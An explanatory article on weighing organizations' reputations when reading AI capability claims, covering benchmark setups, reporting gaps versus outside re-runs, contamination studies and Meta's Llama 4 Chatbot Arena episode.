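# How much an organization's reputation should count when reading its AI capability claims

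## What a capability claim is and what a reporter's name can add

A capability claim is a public statement that an AI system can do something. The organization that built the system usually makes the claim and supports it with a test score, a demonstration or a finished piece of work such as a program or a proof. Most readers cannot check it because they lack access to the system, the money to run it through hundreds of test tasks, or training in the subject. So they rely partly on the reputation of whoever reports it. Whether that is reasonable depends on how organizations produce these claims and what outsiders can do to test them.

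Claims in the same announcement can have different kinds of support. When Anthropic launched its language model Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it said the model was state of the art on nearly all the tests the company had run and had played the video game Pokémon FireRed from start to finish using only screenshots. It also relayed a report from the payments company Stripe that the model had converted a codebase of 50 million lines in a day, which would have taken a team more than two months by hand. Another organization with access to the model can repeat the tests, but for the Stripe result readers have only Stripe's word, relayed by a company with a product to sell.

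Such announcements rely mostly on benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare systems. Benchmarks have also influenced the field as a whole. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) dates the deep-learning boom to 2012, when a neural network beat its rivals on ImageNet, a benchmark for classifying images.

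### The parts of a score

Anthropic reported that Fable 5 scored 84.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer terminal. That figure depends on at least the model version, the benchmark, the harness, the number of attempts and the scoring rule.

Anthropic released one model in two versions. The public got Fable 5, with filters that pass requests about cybersecurity, biology and some other topics to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A small group of approved users got Mythos 5, with some of those filters lifted. Mythos 5 scored 88.0% on the same benchmark, according to a table that the trade magazine R&D World (2026) compiled from company documents. Fable 5's filters passed requests to Opus 4.8 in 20.9% of its trials, according to the website Agentpedia, so its 84.3% score partly measures Opus 4.8.

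A benchmark's name does not fully specify which tasks the model attempted. Benchmarks have versions, and evaluators sometimes skip tasks. The research group Epoch AI points out that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 software-repair problems in SWE-bench Verified when it tested its o3 and o4-mini models, because of trouble with the test infrastructure.

The harness, sometimes called a scaffold, is the software around a model in a test that sets its tools, its memory between steps and its prompts. Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness with a single command-line tool. The table in R&D World lists Fable 5 at 84.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 83.4%, but GPT-5.5's score comes from a different harness, OpenAI's own Codex CLI. Digital Applied (2026), in a reading of the system card (the technical report that accompanies a model), reports that Anthropic took its rivals' figures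 from their published documents and did not re-run the tests. The one-point gap is therefore a difference between two combinations of model and harness.

Researchers disagree about how much the harness matters. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that on long tasks, it often matters more than the choice among models of similar strength. Claude Opus 4.5 went from 45.9% to 55.4% on a difficult coding benchmark when only the harness changed, and Grok 4 went from 58.6% in a standard harness to between 72% and 75% in one built by its developer, xAI. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) tested seven models in three widely used harnesses, then repeated the runs unchanged. No harness led consistently. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching harnesses changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same as repeating the run.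 Harnesses still differed considerably with individual models, though. One trailed by 8 to 9 points with one model and led by 14 with another.

Liu and Han have the better design, since most of the earlier comparisons used single runs and cannot separate the harness's effect from luck. But they compared finished products on a few benchmarks, and the effect may differ on others. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found that different harnesses ranked models in much the same order on one benchmark and in very different orders on another, though the lower agreement estimate had wide uncertainty. A developer that tunes a harness to its own model is looking for the kind of favorable pairing that Liu and Han show can exist, so an average effect near zero should not much reassure someone reading that developer's announcement.

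The number of attempts matters because the same model can pass a task once and fail it the next time. A reporter may publish the result of a single run, the average of several runs, or a pass@k score, which gives credit if any of k attempts succeeds. The method can vary even within one document. In the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reports 93.2% for Mythos 5 on a multilingual knowledge test from a single trial, and 92.9% on a test in Indian languages averaged over five trials.

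A model can also get two very different scores, both true, depending on what the tester counts as a success and how it treats questions the model doesn't answer. In *Claude Fable 5* (2026), Vals AI, a company that tests other companies' models, reported a score of 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. For that score, it let Opus 4.8 answer whatever Fable 5 refused. Vals AI also published a score that counted each refusal as a wrong answer. That score was 55.56%, which moved the model from second place to 94th, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter.

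Two honest reporters can disagree in the same way. In an invented example, a company and a university group test the same version of the company's model on the same 100 programming tasks. The university group uses a common harness, allows one attempt per task and counts a crash as a failure. The model solves 60 tasks, so the group publishes 60%. The company's harness lets the model run and repair its own code, which raises the number solved to 65. The company also allows three attempts per task and gives credit if any of them works, which raises it to 72. Four of the unsolved tasks crashed because of a faulty test server, so the company excludes them and publishes 72 out of 96, or 75%. The reporting gap, meaning the developer's score minus the score from an outside test, is 15 points: five from the harness, seven from the extra attempts and three from the scoring rule. If the company states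 its settings, a careful reader can work most of this out. If it only prints "75%" in a chart, the reader can't distinguish its score from a made-up one.

### How a claim can fail

Sometimes the number is false because nobody obtained it or because a bug in the test code produced it. Chan, who works on evaluating models, wrote in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (2024) that outright fraud was rare and that specific benchmark figures in companies' announcements were almost always correct, even where the headlines misled. This is an experienced practitioner's judgement about the leading laboratories of the time, and it isn't based on a count.

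More often, a number is true only for a special setup. Chan's example is OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o in 2024. OpenAI reported that the model scored 88.7% on a broad knowledge test when prompted to reason step by step, and compared that with rivals' scores obtained without such prompting. GPT-4o scored 87.2% when tested the same way as the rivals. A caption disclosed the method used for GPT-4o, but a reader could easily miss that the other models were tested without it.

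A reporter can also publish only the favorable part of a larger set of results without saying so, which is called selective reporting. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which ten runs of one unchanged setup on SWE-bench Verified differed by as much as 6 points. A developer that published only the top run would report a score a few points above its own average without having a better system. Developers can also select among benchmarks or prompts. *Best Practice* (2026), published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises evaluators against adjusting prompts on the same questions that produce the final score. The network has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, and its guidance lists this among the most common and most consequential mistakes in evaluation. Making several attempts is harmless if the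 reporter states the rule for them, because readers can then allow for it. Without that disclosure, readers can't tell from the published figure whether it was selected.

Even an accurate, typical and fully explained number may not show the ability claimed in the headline. Researchers say a test has construct validity when it measures what its users say it measures. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, observes that the field often treats a good score on a mathematics benchmark as if it were a general ability to reason mathematically. Many benchmarks come with no evidence to justify that inference. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that 53.4% of the articles presented evidence of construct validity. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 16%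 of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

A common cause of this failure is contamination, which occurs when test questions or answers are in a model's training data, so the model may recall an answer instead of working it out. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* gave contamination and bad tests as the two reasons for dropping a benchmark that the whole industry had been quoting. OpenAI had audited 27.6% of the problems, ones that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of those had test cases that rejected working solutions. A model can also find answers during the test itself. When Liu and Han gave their agents web access in early runs, the agents fetched the real repair from the code-sharing site GitHub in 71% of the trials with DeepSeek and Qwen models. Liu and Han discarded those runs because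 the scores, though a correct record of tests passed, would have been very poor evidence of skill at repairing software.

Competition makes this worse. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) connects this effect to Goodhart's law, the warning that a statistical measure becomes less reliable once people compete on it.

### How outsiders check

In an outside re-run, someone other than the developer tests the same system on the same benchmark. This can expose a false number, and it often reveals a special setup. It does much less to establish construct validity, which is whether the benchmark measures the ability it is meant to measure, because it repeats the same test. It also requires access, which the developer controls. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that nobody outside Anthropic could evaluate Mythos 5 at its launch because the company had not released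 it publicly. It also reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which keeps a private set of reasoning puzzles, declined to run its verified tests even on the public Fable 5 because Anthropic would have retained the questions for 30 days.

Evaluators make mistakes too. Epoch AI tested several open models, which many companies host, and found that the score depended on the host, with some returning empty or cut-off answers. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to compare early results with the developer's scores and investigate large discrepancies. This is sensible, but an evaluator who looks for bugs mainly when the result disagrees with the developer's will agree with the developer somewhat too often.

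A replication is an independent attempt to obtain a published result again, from the authors' materials or from the description alone. Working from the description alone is the harder test, because the replicators must write their own code and build their own system. Success is strong evidence that the method works for people other than its inventors, but failure is harder to interpret, since the original may have been wrong or the description may have left out something that mattered. Zhang and colleagues complain that outsiders struggle to reproduce agent scores when the developer has not fully specified the harness.

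A reader can check some claims by examining only what the system produced. A mathematician can read a proof, or run it through software that checks each step, without knowing who or what wrote it. The reporter's name then hardly matters for judging whether that output is correct. It still matters for claims about how the output was produced, such as how much people helped and how many attempts failed first. Anthropic reported that nine of 14 protein targets in one study with Mythos 5 yielded strong candidates for drug design. Another laboratory could make and test those candidates, but it would still have to rely on Anthropic for the number of targets tried.

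### Fame, track record and incentives

The word "reputation" covers several things that a reader should consider separately. Fame is how widely known an organization is. A track record is what the organization has claimed before, who tested those claims and what they found. Incentives are what the organization gains if people believe the claim and loses if someone shows it to be wrong.

Fame is indirectly useful because outsiders test famous companies' systems sooner and more often, so a famous company tends to accumulate a record, good or bad. Without those checks, fame only means that readers recognize the name. A track record is also limited to particular kinds of claim. A company whose benchmark scores have held up for years has shown that it reports benchmark scores carefully, but that is weaker evidence about its first announcement of a scientific discovery. A company's incentives can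 also change from one announcement to the next.

Reporters differ in all these respects. Large laboratories such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind sell access to their models and have a strong interest in appearing ahead of one another. They also expect others to check anything they release quickly. For example, Vals AI published its own results for Fable 5 on launch day, including 80.52% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Startups may have no track record, and a single striking score can bring them customers and investors. University groups gain mainly from publication. They often describe their methods in more detail than companies do, but may lack the computing power to test a result at full scale.

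Outside evaluators such as Epoch AI, Vals AI and some government bodies do not sell the models they test. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) offers developers voluntary tests on what Defense One (2026) describes as blind data, which is not meant for training. But independence is a matter of degree. Artificial Analysis needed the developer's cooperation to test Fable 5 before launch. OpenRouter, a service that connects users to model hosts, paid for the computing in Epoch AI's comparison of hosts, though Epoch AI says it kept full editorial control. There is also no settled standard yet for holding evaluators to account. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations as "only beginning to emerge."

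The question is how much an organization's name should change a reader's belief in a claim once the reader knows the published evidence. The reader can still infer something from the name about what remains hidden, such as whether the company dropped its bad runs or searched its training data for the test questions. The name is very little help in judging whether the benchmark measures the ability in the headline, because an honest and careful organization can choose a poor test. Suppose a company with a long record of checked claims and a startup with no record announce the same score. If both release their systems and outside evaluators obtain that score within a week, the reader has little reason left to treat the two results differently. If neither releases anything, the difference in track record may be most of the evidence the reader has, and how much it is worth depends on how often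 earlier claims of that kind have held up.

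## How closely developers' scores match outside re-runs

The most direct evidence on whether developers' past benchmark claims held up comes from comparing their scores with those from outside re-runs. Epoch AI found gaps too small to distinguish from chance on one science test, while a project covering 15 benchmarks found that developers' scores were 5 points higher on average. Much of the disagreement seems to come from how the researchers chose and matched the scores they compared. None of these comparisons can show whether a model memorized the test.

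### Eight models on one science test

Epoch AI compared its own scores on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, with those in developers' papers, blog posts and documentation. It did this for the best model it had tested from each of eight developers.

| Model | Developer's score (%) | Epoch AI's score (%) | Gap (points) | Epoch AI's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
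| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6 (from a third party) | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

The standard error measures how far a score would typically move by luck alone. For each model, Epoch AI checked whether the gap between the developer's score and the outside re-run was more than about twice the standard error, the usual threshold for statistical significance. No gap was that large, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic overstatement is rare.

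That test was too weak to show much. With standard errors of 2 to 3.2 points, a gap had to exceed roughly 4 to 6 points to count as a discrepancy. Anthropic could have published a score for Opus 4.1 that was 6 points above Epoch AI's and still passed. Testing the models one at a time also hides any small excess common to the developers' scores.

Averaging the gaps gives a better answer, after excluding Mistral's figure. Mistral published no GPQA score, so Epoch AI substituted a third party's result that the company had endorsed. The other seven gaps total 8.0 points, an average of +1.14. The standard error of that average is 1.02 (the square root of the sum of the seven squared standard errors, divided by seven), so the 95% interval runs from about −0.9 to +3.1 points. The data are compatible with no inflation and with average inflation of 3 points, but they fit badly with an average of 5.

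The interval is probably too wide. Six of the seven gaps are positive, and their standard deviation is only 1.0 point, less than independent errors of 2 to 3 points would produce. This is probably because Epoch AI's standard errors include random variation from the choice of test questions. The developers and Epoch AI used the same questions, so that variation affects both scores alike and cancels in the gap between them. Estimating the uncertainty from the spread of the gaps instead gives a standard error of about 0.4, which would make +1.1 a small but probably real excess, although seven models are weak evidence for this.

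Scores on GPQA Diamond are also easier to match than those on many benchmarks, because its questions are multiple-choice and a model can answer them without tools, which leaves a developer little to tune. A developer could raise the score by asking the model each question many times and submitting the most common answer, but Epoch AI found no sign that anyone had done this. A comparison on one benchmark also wouldn't reveal selective reporting elsewhere, which people complained about after Meta launched Llama 4.

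### A wider comparison

*Close, But How Close?* (2026), from the AI safety research fellowship SPAR, compares developers' scores with outside scores on 15 benchmarks. Donahue, a SPAR fellow, built the dataset. The developers' scores came mainly from LLM Stats, a website that collects them from papers and announcements, and the outside scores from Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI's database. Many of the 447 models had no score that could be paired, which left 194 pairs. The developer's score was higher by 5.0 points on average, with a 95% interval of 3.51 to 6.55.

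If the pairs are independent, the width of that interval implies that the individual gaps have a standard deviation of about 11 points, compared with 1 point in Epoch AI's data. Subtracting five points from every developer's score would correct the average but still leave many models' scores far off.

SPAR reports its mean bias inconsistently. Its methodology page, *How We Built This*, gives the example of MiMo-V2-Flash, which scored 83.7% on GPQA Diamond according to its developer and 83.5% according to Artificial Analysis. The page calls this 0.2-point gap typical of the mean bias, which SPAR gives elsewhere as 5.0 points. A few very large gaps could pull the mean up to 5 while the median stayed near zero, in which case most developers would be accurate and a minority far off. The description may instead be left over from an earlier version of the data. The page doesn't show which explanation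 is right. The 5.0 figure has better support, since SPAR repeats it and gives an interval for it, but it should be treated as provisional.

There are other reasons for caution. A language model matched the names of models and benchmarks across the three sources, and judged whether two testers had used the same setup when the records didn't make that clear. SPAR's audit of the project found 27 methodological problems, including a bias in which variants of a model it selected. This bias can create a gap even when nobody misreported anything, for example when a developer tests a model at its highest reasoning effort and the matched outside score comes from a lower setting.

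Donahue's main purpose was to measure how far Chinese models trail American ones, so the project also compared how the two countries' developers report scores. SPAR's page gives a p-value of 0.29 for the difference, meaning that if there were no real difference, one at least this large would appear by chance 29% of the time. Donahue's description of the project on another page gives 0.13. The two pages list slightly different numbers of models, so they may reflect different versions of the data. Neither value is significant by the usual standard of 0.05.

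SPAR takes this to mean that neither country's developers are uniquely untrustworthy. The data contain no evidence of a large difference, but they are too scattered to show that the two groups are equal. Even if the 194 pairs were split evenly between the countries, the uncertainty would be about 3 points either way. Epoch AI's seven models are a small sample, but they don't suggest that Chinese developers are worse. The two Chinese gaps average +0.1, and the five American ones average +1.6.

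Donahue puts the American lead in capability at 1.4% to 6.8%, depending on the index. The average gap between developers' scores and outside re-runs is about the same size, so comparing one country's developer-reported scores with another's outside scores could accidentally create or erase the lead.

### How often there is a second score

Most published scores can't be compared with another party's score, because no other party has reported one. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) combined public results contributed by 30 organizations. In June 2026 their database held 101,955 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. These results covered 49,865 combinations of one model and one benchmark, and for 98.2% of these combinations only one party had reported a score.

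The only reporter is often an outsider, so the 98% figure doesn't mean that 98% of developers' claims go unchecked. On MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, 383 of 401 models had only outside scores, 6 had only a developer's and 12 had both. Outsiders had therefore tested two-thirds of the 18 models with a developer-reported score. Outside coverage is thinner for agentic benchmarks, on which a model works through many steps with tools. Developers were the only reporters in 15.1% of cases there, compared with 0.8% for safety benchmarks. The harness can also change results most on agentic tests.

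Reuel and colleagues count a disagreement when the highest and lowest scores differ by more than 5% of the scale, which is five points for a score out of 100. They found disagreements in 7.2% of the roughly 900 model-benchmark combinations with results from several parties. But they found them in 51.9% (94 of 181) of metric groups, each consisting of one model, one benchmark and one specific measure that at least two organizations had reported.

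The first figure is low largely because of its denominator. Each metric group belongs to a single model-benchmark combination, so the 181 groups can cover at most 181 of the 900 combinations. The other 700 or more apparently had no two scores on the same measure, so they count in the total even though no disagreement was possible. The second figure, about half, better reflects how often two organizations' scores for the same thing agree.

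Neither figure measures how often developers exaggerate. Both include disagreements where the developer's score was the lower one, or where neither score came from the developer. For example, Hugging Face reported a score of 20.9% for Llama 3.2 on MMLU-Pro, while Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. Meta, which built Llama 3.2, released it in several sizes, so the database may have merged two different models. When Reuel and colleagues checked samples of their name-matching by hand, it was right for 98.3% of models but only 77.4% of benchmarks. A wrong match can make scores appear to disagree when they don't. The threshold also doesn't account for chance, which can move a score by several points on a small test.

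### Why the studies disagree

Epoch AI compared results on one simple test, using one evaluator and one model per developer. That comes fairly close to isolating misreporting, but it leaves out the benchmarks on which setups differ most. Donahue's comparison covers more benchmarks, so it includes more differences in setup, and it also contains some matching errors. Donahue's example pair is from GPQA Diamond and differs by 0.2 points, much like Epoch AI's results. It's quite possible that developers' scores are accurate to a point or so on GPQA Diamond and much further from outsiders' scores on other tests.

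Donahue tried to exclude pairs with different setups, but the information needed to do this is often missing. Reuel and colleagues looked for two basic settings: temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, and maximum answer length. For the 180 model-benchmark combinations with scores from both developers and outsiders, the developers' entries in the database included neither setting, and the outsiders' entries included only 16.6% of them on average. Someone comparing such records has little basis for telling a different setup from a misleading claim.

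Donahue's 5 points are therefore best read as the combined effect of harnesses, extra attempts, reasoning settings, selective reporting and bad matches. The figure helps a buyer guess what score an outsider would get. It is much weaker evidence about honesty, because a developer can have a large gap despite openly stating an unusual setup, or a small one despite picking its best run on a simple test. In *Evaluation Cards*, about half of the metric groups differed by more than 5 points, which makes it harder to believe that 0.2 points is typical outside GPQA Diamond. But the two databases overlap only partly, so this doesn't resolve the conflict in SPAR's figures.

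### Why a re-run can reproduce an inflated score

Contamination doesn't show up in any of these gaps. Suppose a model can work out the answers to 60% of a benchmark's questions and has memorized enough of the others to score 80%. The developer and an outsider using the same settings will both get 80%, because the memorized answers help in both tests. The reporting gap is zero, although the score overstates the model's skill by 20 points.

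In symbols, let *a* be the score the model would earn through skill and *c* the extra points from memorized answers. Let *s* be the effect of the tester's setup and choice of runs, with one value for the developer and another for the outsider:

developer's score = *a* + *c* + *s*(developer)

outsider's score = *a* + *c* + *s*(outsider)

Subtracting the second line from the first removes both *a* and *c*, leaving the difference between the two values of *s*. A small difference is good evidence that the developer ran the test in an ordinary way and reported the result honestly, but it provides no evidence about *c*.

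In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested four base models, which have learned to continue text but have not yet been trained to act as assistants. They gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models went on to write out other questions from the same test, with the correct answers, although none of this was in the input. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole question, any answer options and the reference answer.

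Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and its output included a spelling mistake from the original. It also reproduced 85.4% of OpenBookQA, a science quiz, and 80.1% of GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems. DeepSeek's base model reproduced 9.1% of HumanEval and none of OpenBookQA.

Qin and colleagues also ran 20 benchmarks in the ordinary way, then recalculated the scores with every leaked question marked wrong.

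| Base model | Developer | Ordinary average | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | DeepSeek | 77.95 | 76.48 |
| Hy3-preview-Base | Tencent | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Base | Xiaomi | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | Baidu | 85.17 | 68.55 |

ERNIE went from first place to last. The figures in the "ordinary average" column come from an outside test, in which ERNIE scored 100% on HumanEval. If Baidu had published the same score, Donahue's method would have recorded no gap between the developer's result and the outside one.

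The adjusted averages are not estimates of skill. ERNIE's HumanEval score fell from 100% to 3.66% because the adjustment removes credit even for problems the model might have solved unaided. The adjustment also misses answers that a model has memorized but doesn't recite, so a low leakage figure doesn't establish that the training data were clean. The researchers tested no American models, but there is no reason to think contamination is confined to China. When OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified, its discussion of contamination covered its own GPT-5.2 as well as Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash.

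Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes that every coding leaderboard have an audit trail, including checks for leaked answers and a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks. The second score would be especially useful because readers could see how much of the first depended on doubtful questions. They can't learn this from an outside re-run of the full benchmark.

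### Tests with newly written questions

The best way to estimate *c* is to write new questions of the same kind and see how far the scores fall. If the new questions are exactly as hard as the old ones, the drop is the part of the score that came from familiarity. Equal difficulty is hard to ensure, and the studies differ in how well they achieve it.

An early example is *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), which introduced GSM1k, a new set of problems modeled on GSM8K. Accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new set, and several model families did worse across almost all their sizes and versions. Models that were more likely to generate the text of GSM8K problems tended to have larger drops, which suggests that contamination was one cause. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop, and even the worst-affected families could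 solve many problems they had not seen. This gave readers in 2024 some reason to trust the top developers' arithmetic scores more than some other developers'.

Later results on harder mathematics are worse for the leaders. *VeRA* (2026) took problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for high-school students, and generated variants by changing their parameters, using a program to calculate each new answer. All 16 models scored lower on the variants, by 14.2 points on average. To check whether the variants were harder, the researchers applied the same procedure to BeyondAIME, a difficult set of problems that had circulated much less, and scores fell by about a point. That leaves about 13 points (95% interval, 9.9 to 16.4) that a change in difficulty doesn't easily explain.

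The control makes this much better evidence than a comparison of old and new scores alone. The drop was also twice as large for the 2024 competition as for the study's other year, whose problems had circulated for less time. One would expect this if models picked up the problems from public sources, which could happen without any developer intending it. All 16 models were affected, so a reader could not have avoided the issue by trusting only developers with good reputations.

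Software tests are harder to interpret. In May 2026, VentureBeat reported on DeepSWE, a benchmark of newly written programming tasks. The leading models' scores spanned 30 points on the older SWE-Bench Pro and 70 points on DeepSWE. GPT-5.5 led DeepSWE with 70%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 54%, its Sonnet 4.6 scored 32%, and its smaller Haiku 4.5 scored zero, down from 39% on SWE-Bench Pro. VentureBeat suggested that contamination had inflated some mid-tier models' scores on the older test. It may have, but DeepSWE's tasks are also longer and harder, so a weak model could score zero on them even if it had never seen answers to the older test. Either way, the spread among Anthropic's three models is a reason not to judge any one model by its developer's name.

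New tests also become familiar over time. By November, Qin and colleagues were using DeepSWE as the familiar test and comparing it with MaxxBench, which Lo and Lo had made by changing the requirements or starting code of 89 DeepSWE tasks. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, fell from 83.8% on the original tasks to 68.0% on the changed ones. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. Because the comparison had no control like the one in *VeRA*, some of the drop could reflect harder tasks. But both models still solved more than 60% of the changed tasks, so familiarity can't account for most of their original scores.

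In May 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST that tests AI models, found that DeepSeek V4 was roughly level with leading American models on the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report. It lagged behind them on several others, including private reasoning puzzles and unpublished programming tasks. CAISI had committed to its list of benchmarks in advance, so it didn't pick them after seeing where DeepSeek did badly. But the result doesn't show that contamination caused the gap, because the two sets of benchmarks measure different skills and DeepSeek may have reported the ones that suited its model. CAISI is also part of the US government, and it was comparing American models with a Chinese one.

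CAISI's July assessment of GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was more favorable to the developer. Z.ai had called it the strongest open-source model on standard coding benchmarks. CAISI judged that it was probably the most capable open-weight model (one that anyone can download) at its release, though behind the leading American models.

A company's record can change from one model to the next. Qin and colleagues gave two of Moonshot's models tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, whose automatic grader applies some rules that the instructions don't mention. One task asks for a harmonization in the style of a Bach chorale without specifying how high or low each voice may go. When the researchers prompted Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it gave all four vocal ranges that the grader checks. While solving tasks normally, it mentioned apparent hidden rules in 9 of 63, compared with one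 for the earlier Kimi K3. An automatic judge made these counts, so some of the cases may be mistaken, but Schaeffer and Räuker had earlier found the same contrast between the two models. A reader who trusted Kimi K3.1 Pro because a check of Kimi K3 had found almost no such cases would have been misled.

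## Meta's Llama 4 and the selection of favorable results

Llama 4 is one of the best-known cases of a large company publishing a misleading score. Meta obtained that score with a version of the model that the public could not download. The test was not GPQA Diamond, on which Epoch AI's re-run of Llama 4 Maverick gave no reason to doubt Meta's score.

### The April 2025 launch

Meta released two language models, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick, in early April 2025. Its announcement reported a score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of Maverick on Chatbot Arena (also called LMArena), a public leaderboard where people choose between answers from two unnamed models. The score put that version in second place, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the leaderboard's rules didn't specifically forbid customized versions and that Meta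 had correctly labelled this one "Experimental". But Meta didn't tell readers that the score did not apply to the model they could download.

Testers soon reported that Maverick did much worse elsewhere than its rank suggested. The leaderboard's operators responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests, with the prompts, answers and votes. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, reproduced their statement on April 8. In it, they said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the model to appeal to human voters. They also promised to add the downloadable version to the leaderboard and update their policies.

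The published contests showed long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Chatbot Arena's style control correction estimates how much length and formatting sway votes and removes that effect. With the correction on, the experimental version fell from second place to fifth. The downloadable version stood at 32nd on April 12. Length and formatting, at least as the correction measures them, seem to explain only a small part of the difference between the two versions. Tone may explain some of the rest, or the experimental version may have given better answers. The Decoder also cautioned that a drop of 30 places sounds worse than it is, because many models' scores were nearly the same.

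Some of the poor early results were not Meta's fault. The testing company Artificial Analysis at first marked multiple-choice answers wrong if the model wrote "The best answer is A" instead of using the expected format. After it accepted that wording, Scout's score on the company's index rose from 36 to 43 and Maverick's from 49 to 50. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, blamed the uneven quality on hosting services that had not yet set the models up properly.

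That explanation is less convincing for long documents. Meta advertised that Scout could take in 10 million tokens (word fragments) at once. On a story comprehension test by the website Fiction.live, Scout scored 15.6% and Maverick 28.1% at 120,000 tokens, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90.6%. Meta's figure may be accurate as an input limit, but it's a poor guide to how much text Scout can understand.

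### What Meta admitted

A more serious accusation came from an anonymous writer who claimed to be resigning from Meta. Neowin's *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations* reports that the writer alleged managers had suggested mixing benchmark questions into the later stages of training. Al-Dahle flatly denied that Meta had trained on test sets. The GPQA re-run can't settle the matter, because re-running a benchmark doesn't reveal whether the model was trained on its questions.

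Meta made narrower concessions. It acknowledged from the start that an experimental version had earned the Chatbot Arena score, and it later said that it had optimized this version for chat. Later in April, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in an interview with the podcast host Patel, titled *Mark Zuckerberg*, that it had been "relatively easy" to tune a version of Maverick to rank near the top. He added that the released version, which by then ranked 35th, had no such tuning, and he used the case as an example of why people should be careful with benchmarks.

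In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that Llama 4's "results were fudged a little bit," according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. A fuller quotation in Slashdot's *Results Were Fudged* adds that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results."

This may refer only to what was already known, that Meta used one version for Chatbot Arena and another for the standard tests, or it may mean that Meta tuned several versions for several benchmarks. In the quotations, LeCun doesn't name the benchmarks or say that Meta trained on test questions. He was senior enough to have heard what happened, but he had also said that he'd had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models since the first Llama, and he was leaving to start a company based on a rival approach. His remarks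 are good evidence that people inside Meta considered the results misleading, and weaker evidence about what the team did.

The episode affected how people received Meta's next model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. Fortune (2026) wrote that the model seemed to make Meta competitive again if independent tests confirmed its scores, and reminded readers of Llama 4. It said Meta had admitted using specialized, unreleased versions to raise scores in particular areas, although Meta's own statements in April 2025 covered only one version on one leaderboard. Fortune's caution was reasonable, but much of the organization had changed. According to LeCun, Zuckerberg lost confidence in everyone involved in Llama 4 and sidelined the whole generative AI group. Meta then hired Alexandr Wang, who now runs a new laboratory for its most advanced models. Someone who trusts Muse Spark's scores less because of Llama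 4 is therefore mostly judging Meta's leadership and incentives, since many of the people who produced the earlier scores had lost their influence or left.

### How votes become ratings

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models, and picks the better one or declares a tie. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, explain how the site ranks models from these votes. Counting the percentage of wins would reward models that happened to meet weak opponents. The site instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that people also use to rate players in games and sports. It gives each model *i* a positive strength π*ᵢ* and assumes that

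probability that *i* beats *j* = π*ᵢ* / (π*ᵢ* + π*ⱼ*)

The site then finds the strengths that best fit all the votes and converts them to a scale like that of chess ratings, where a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. A 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of votes, and a 17-point lead to about 52%.

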